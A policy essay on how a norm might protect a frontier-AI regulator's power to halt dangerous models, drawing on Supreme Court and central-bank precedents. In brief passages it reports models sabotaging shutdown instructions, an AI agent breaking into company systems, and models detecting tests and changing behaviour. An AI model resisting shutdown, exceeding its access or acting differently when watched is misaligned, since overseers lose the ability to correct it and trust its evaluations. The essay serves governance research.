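No ordinary regulator appears to have a norm protecting its powers, so any account of how a frontier-AI regulator might gain one has to draw on the two norms that did form, against changing the size of the Supreme Court and against political pressure over interest rates. Two examples can't prove much, but if either norm formed without a given condition, that condition isn't necessary for norms in general.

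One example of a proposed regulatory power is in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. After certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, the homeland security secretary could order a developer to act. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the order would have to be proportionate, and might only limit access or disable one capability at first.

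Suppose Congress gave a federal regulator a halt power of this kind. Removing it would be more likely to become unacceptable if:

1. both parties expected to need the regulator;
2. the power was simple enough for people to notice its removal;
3. some group reacted quickly to an attack on it, as bond investors do for central banks;
4. the regulator had a record of restraint and competence;
5. people remembered a disaster and blamed it on the lack of such a power.

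#### Both parties expect to need the regulator

In the model of mutual restraint, a party has no reason to hold back if it values nothing its rival could strip. A convention has the same weakness, because voters are unlikely to punish their own party for attacking a body they never expect to want. It therefore seems necessary that each party expects to want the regulator at some time, but this is not sufficient. Both parties have relied on the federal courts, whose jurisdiction Republicans defended in 1880 and Democrats defended in 2004, yet both have also voted to limit them.

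American politicians partly meet the condition. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both have sponsors from each party. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told a conference that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. The Trump administration has used export controls to hold back models. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Trump has also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and an administration that can improvise with export controls may see no need for a regulator.

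An independent court can protect whichever party is out of office. *Trump v. Slaughter* adds a difficulty for a halt power, because that party might fear that a president who controlled it would use it against companies the president dislikes. Each party would then want the power while governing and welcome its removal while in opposition. Congress could reduce this fear by requiring a judge to confirm each halt order within a few days.

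#### People would notice its removal

The norms on the Supreme Court's size and on interest rates each rest on a fairly simple rule. The courts' jurisdiction has no such obvious line, and no norm protects it. A norm therefore also seems to need a somewhat clear line, but that is not enough, since Congress openly banned the FTC's rule on children's advertising in 1980 and has kept the ban ever since.

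Voters can easily understand the halt power, which lets the government order a company to switch off a dangerous model. Other parts of frontier-AI regulation are harder to follow. The federal draft of June 2026 combined safety plans, six-monthly audits and several disclosure duties. According to Broadband Breakfast, it defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of AI behaviour or misuse. Few voters could tell whether an amendment had weakened such a scheme.

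#### Someone reacts quickly

Bond investors help protect central banks, but they did not stop Turkey's president from pressing for low interest rates. The norm against changing the Supreme Court's size formed without any group that reacts as quickly as bond investors do.

No group's reaction would yet make it unacceptable to remove a frontier-AI regulator's powers. Investors in AI developers might welcome the end of the halt power. The auditors whom the FRONTIER Act would license might protest the loss of their work, but legislators could dismiss them as self-interested. Insurers would be more persuasive. If they raised hospitals' or banks' premiums for covering AI failures in the week after a repeal, everyone could see a financial cost of the repeal. At present this is only a possibility.

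#### The regulator has a good record

A good record helps a regulator keep its powers, but it isn't necessary. The FTC's reputation as a "national nanny" made it easier to attack, and Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies become safer once they have survived their first years. But the Federal Reserve gained supervisory powers after the 2008 financial crisis despite its own failures, and the norm against changing the Supreme Court's size grew stronger while many politicians thought the Court reckless.

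Frontier-AI regulators have barely started to build a reputation for competence, and even an excellent regulator would struggle to prove its competence. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Officials could therefore approve a model in good faith and be wrong. If they halted a dangerous model in time, nobody could be sure that it would have caused harm.

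#### People remember a disaster

Legislatures often create powers in response to disasters. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and the Dodd–Frank Act, which followed the financial crisis. The memory of a disaster does not always protect those powers. Dodd–Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Congress nearly halved the bureau's maximum funding 15 years later. A norm against weakening an institution can also form without a disaster, since Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court failed before it could do any harm.

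AI regulation's closest equivalent to such a memory is the breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the company's systems. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later and cited the incident, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported. But the bill's halt power would probably not have applied, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders. This breach began in a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach is therefore hard to blame on the lack of that power.

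A worse incident could change this, and is the event most likely to create a norm against removing the regulator's powers. But those powers are supposed to prevent such incidents, and Mark and Scher warn that, with AI, acting only after a catastrophe may be too late.

#### Whether the two necessary conditions are enough

The Food and Drug Administration nearly meets both conditions that seem necessary. Voters in both parties take medicines, and the agency's core power is simple. A company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Congress has never come close to repealing that rule. But in 1994 it let companies sell dietary supplements without approval, and in 2018 it let people with life-threatening illnesses try some unapproved drugs without the agency's permission. Exemptions to a well-known power may therefore remain a normal part of politics even when abolishing that power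 would be unacceptable.

### Five ways to remove a halt power

Suppose Congress has enacted the halt power, a norm against repealing it has formed, and a new majority wants to get rid of the power. The majority could try five different bills.

A bill that repealed the power without replacing it would clearly breach the norm, and its sponsors would have to explain why nobody should be able to stop a dangerous model.

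A bill that transferred the power from Homeland Security to the Commerce Department would be harder to judge. Governments often move powers for good reasons, as Britain did with bank supervision, but a transfer can also leave a power with an agency that lacks the staff or the will to use it. Critics of the June 2026 draft thought its plan to "federalize" three states' frontier-AI laws was hard to distinguish from eliminating them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft did, however, offer new federal duties in exchange.

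The majority could instead raise the threshold that determines which models the law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, and only if the company earned at least $500 million a year from them. Suppose six models meet the revenue test, and their computing power cost $120 million, $180 million, $250 million, $400 million, $700 million and $1.2 billion. A bill that changed only the first figure, from $100 million to $1 billion, would exempt five of the six.

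Congress might not even need to change the number, because the cost of building a model with given abilities tends to fall. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training run of its V3 model. That is about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out experiments and later training, but it is so far below $100 million that a fixed threshold could miss very capable models.

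The majority could use an appropriations rider to bar the regulator from spending money on issuing or enforcing a halt order, and could renew the ban each year without amending the statute.

If the original law had an expiry date, the majority could let the power lapse without any member having to vote for removal. Posner and Vermeule describe sunset clauses as the mirror image of entrenchment. An entrenching clause stops a later legislature from ending a law by voting against it, while a sunset clause stops it from keeping a law by doing nothing.

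The higher threshold, the rider and the lapsed sunset could each leave the regulator unable to halt any important model. None would breach a norm against repeal, because such a norm concerns a visible vote to delete the power. A member who raised the threshold could say, perhaps correctly, that the old figure was out of date. One who voted for the rider could say that it lasted only a year and that the government needed a budget. After a lapse, members could blame the other chamber or a crowded calendar.

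The regulator's defenders would have to argue about how many models the law should cover or how much the agency should spend, and people who oppose repeal may disagree about both. Attacks short of repeal can fail, as most of the EPA riders did, or meet little public resistance, as the exemption of swaps from the CFTC's authority did.

### Design choices that could help

#### A narrow mandate

A narrow mandate makes the removal of a regulator's powers easier to notice. If Congress put the power to halt models in its own short statute, legislators could rewrite the rules on audits and reports without changing that power. The regulator would also make fewer enemies. But an agency that did nothing except halt models might not know enough about them to decide when to act.

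*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, suggests one way to supply that knowledge. It favours giving enforcement powers to an independent frontier-AI regulator and keeping the government's AI Security Institute as a separate source of expertise. Developers may be more open with scientists who can't punish them. Good advice from the Institute would also help the regulator build a record of competence.

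#### Protected funding

Protected funding does not directly help meet any of the five conditions, but it can give a regulator time to build its record, at least until Congress rewrites the funding formula, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The regulator could also collect fees from developers, but with only a handful of them paying, it might become reluctant to upset any developer it depended on for money.

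#### Authority shared among states and countries

Stripping a regulator of its powers brings less gain when it shares authority with other regulators. If Congress repealed the American halt power while the European Commission could still restrict or recall the same model in Europe, a developer that sold in both markets would gain less from the repeal and have less reason to lobby for it. In the numerical example of mutual restraint, a party does better by restraining itself if it expects to spend at least 28% of future periods in opposition. Halving the gain from stripping lowers that threshold to about 16%.

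State regulators can also raise the alarm, because they have lawyers and a stake in the result. Congress can preempt state regulators' powers but not the EU's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts overlap between regulators as part of an institution's resilience, though overlap can also give developers conflicting orders.

#### Treaty commitments

A treaty would give foreign governments a reason to object if a legislature removed the regulator's powers. Levinson and Sachs describe the legal scholar Richard Lazarus's plan for a climate law that would be hard to abandon. He proposed linking the law to treaty obligations to make retreat politically harder. He rejected making it unrepealable, partly because he thought a total ban on amendment too extreme. Levinson and Sachs also discuss the Basel Accords, in which central banks agreed how much capital commercial banks must hold.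 A country that lets its banks hold less departs from an international agreement as well as its own policy.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. It would combine national regulators with an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled partly on nuclear arrangements, and it predicts gradual progress. A treaty would not bind Congress completely, because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. In 1889 the Supreme Court applied this rule to uphold a law that barred Chinese workers from returning to the United States, although earlier treaties had allowed them to return.

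#### Scheduled review

The effect of a scheduled review depends on what happens if Congress ignores it. Under a sunset clause, the power ends unless Congress renews it. Congress could instead require a public review every two years and let the power continue unless it voted otherwise. This would keep the rules current without letting opponents end the power by delaying renewal.

A commission could update the AI threshold, much as one chose which military bases to close. Members of Congress agreed that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to voters who wanted to keep a local one. They therefore gave the choice to a commission, whose list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Under a similar process for the AI threshold, a majority that wanted a much higher figure would have to overrule the commission openly.

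Congress could also set the method of revision in advance. Rost notes that the Food and Drug Administration already uses "predetermined change control plans" for AI medical devices that change after they go on sale. For example, an AI statute could apply to the ten developers that spend the most on training, instead of to every developer that spends more than a fixed sum. Its coverage would then adjust as the industry changed, and any exemption would be easier to notice.

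Rules of procedure offer some further protection. Each chamber could require a hearing and a separate recorded vote before considering any measure that weakened the halt power, including a rider. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) argues that even people who object to one legislature binding another would not reject every such procedural obstacle. But a chamber can waive or change its rules, and a hearing requirement would not stop the power from lapsing under a sunset clause.

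### The case against such a norm

#### Democratic control

A majority that wins an election after promising to loosen AI rules has a strong claim to loosen them. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), argue that a law that stops a later legislature from acting works like a constitutional restraint, and that Congress may create one only through the amendment process. Julian Eule compared Congress to an agent whose authority from the voters runs out at the next election. Other critics of legal entrenchment imagine a defeated majority locking in its whole programme before its successors take office.

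Posner and Vermeule reply to Eule that a company's board may sign contracts that bind later boards. They also argue that every lasting law imposes costs on later majorities, and that nobody thinks all laws should expire with the legislature that passed them. Levinson and Sachs list Roberts and Chemerinsky (*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, 2003) among the critics who consider formal entrenchment a different and more serious problem than its informal equivalents.

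A convention avoids the constitutional objection, because Congress could still repeal the halt power by an ordinary vote. But in one respect it is harder to defend democratically than an entrenched law, which has a text, a date of enactment and a stated way to undo it. Nobody votes to adopt a convention, and nobody can say exactly what would end it. Levinson and Sachs see no reason to think informal entrenchment is generally less harmful than the formal kind, so a convention can't be excused just because no court enforces it.

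#### Regulatory error

The regulator may also be wrong. Eule imagined an entrenched law that cut off money for nuclear weapons for ten years, followed by a threat that only those weapons could deter. An AI regulator might similarly halt a model that companies need to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Delay could also help Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Prabhakar and colleagues report independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models.

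Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment prevents later legislatures from using what they have learned, but argue that this drawback must be weighed against the benefits of commitment, and that the balance differs between policies. They would use sunset clauses where a policy needs more flexibility than usual. Since people are learning about AI quickly, their reasoning counts against entrenching detailed AI rules. It counts less against entrenching a general power to halt a model, which does not depend on any one theory of how models fail.

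#### Capture and abuse

A norm that protects a good regulator would also protect one captured by industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI modelled on financial regulation, warns that a concentrated industry may lobby officials, hire them and shape the wording of rules. Heavy compliance costs could then leave only large developers able to compete. The paper suggests making officials wait before they join a developer, disclosing private meetings and employing technical experts who can check companies' claims.

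The same paper describes the opposite danger, that the regulator itself becomes a threat. Officials with great power over AI developers could use safety reports for surveillance, demand secret access to models or punish companies that had lost political favour. Repeal might then be the best remedy, and a norm against it would make it harder to achieve.

The Civil Aeronautics Board shows how a strong norm against stripping regulators of their powers could do harm. The board controlled American air fares and routes, and it approved no new major national airline in the 40 years before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. It closed in 1985. Some of its duties moved elsewhere, but nobody took over its control of domestic fares, and few people now want that control restored. A strong norm would have protected the established airlines at passengers' expense.

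#### Obsolete rules

AI may change faster than any legislature can amend its laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes thresholds based on a model's features because "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news", and prefers to regulate the companies. It adds that governments may need an entirely different system, either broader or much lighter, once the transition to advanced AI settles. Mark and Scher want strict controls on dangerous models, but they too worry that agency rulemaking may be too slow. If people treated every amendment as an attack on safety, Congress might leave bad rules in place.

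### A norm against removal without replacement

These objections are much stronger against a norm that protects every detail of a regulator's work than against one that protects a single function. Legislators could accept a narrower norm that lets them revise the rules, rename the regulator or move its powers, but does not let them leave the public without anyone able to halt the most capable models. Some senators reasoned similarly before the 99–1 vote on state AI laws, when they objected to displacing those laws without a federal replacement.

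Other important statutes show that people can tell revising a law from removing it. Vermeule recalls in *Superstatutes* that Horwill treated the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which governs how Congress counts presidential votes, as a "constitutional statute". Congress rewrote that law in 2022 with bipartisan support, but leaving no rules for the count would have been a very different act. William Eskridge and John Ferejohn have a broader theory of "superstatutes", laws that grow out of successful social movements and become entrenched along with the agencies that carry them out. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) questions both how that happens and whether it is desirable.

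The narrower norm handles the five imagined bills better than a norm against repeal does:

| Bill | Breach of a norm against repeal? | Breach of a norm against removal without replacement? | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal with no replacement | Yes | Yes | Only what the bill does |
| Transfer to another agency | Unclear | Only if the new agency can't use the power | Whether it has enough staff, money and authority |
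| Higher threshold | No | Only if the most capable models escape | Which models are the most capable |
| Rider blocking enforcement | No | Yes, while it lasts | Whether any other body can act |
| Lapsed sunset | No | Yes, if failing to renew counts as removal | Whether legislators are responsible for inaction |

The narrower norm improves on a norm against repeal, but violations of it are harder to spot, because people have to judge an agency's staffing or a model's abilities rather than notice one vote. An independent testing body could help by reporting, after each change in the law, which leading models the government could still halt. That would make a loss of power easier to see, provided people trusted the body.

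The Civil Aeronautics Board is a harder case for the norm because Congress ended the board's control of fares without giving it to anyone else. The norm would have counted this successful reform as a breach. Legislators could allow an exception where both parties agree that a power is no longer needed. The reform would have qualified, since the Senate passed its deregulation bill by 83 votes to 9 and the House passed its own by 363 to 8. But the exception would also have covered the removal of most swaps from the CFTC's authority, which the House approved almost unanimously in 2000.

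Congress had different evidence for the two decisions. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged much less than regulated airlines did for similar distances, so Congress could see what would happen without the board. It had no comparable example of a large swaps market that had gone through a financial crisis without oversight.

An exception could therefore require evidence as well as agreement, but evidence about a halt power would be hard to get. If one country abolished its power and had no disaster for ten years, that could mean the power was unnecessary or the country was lucky.
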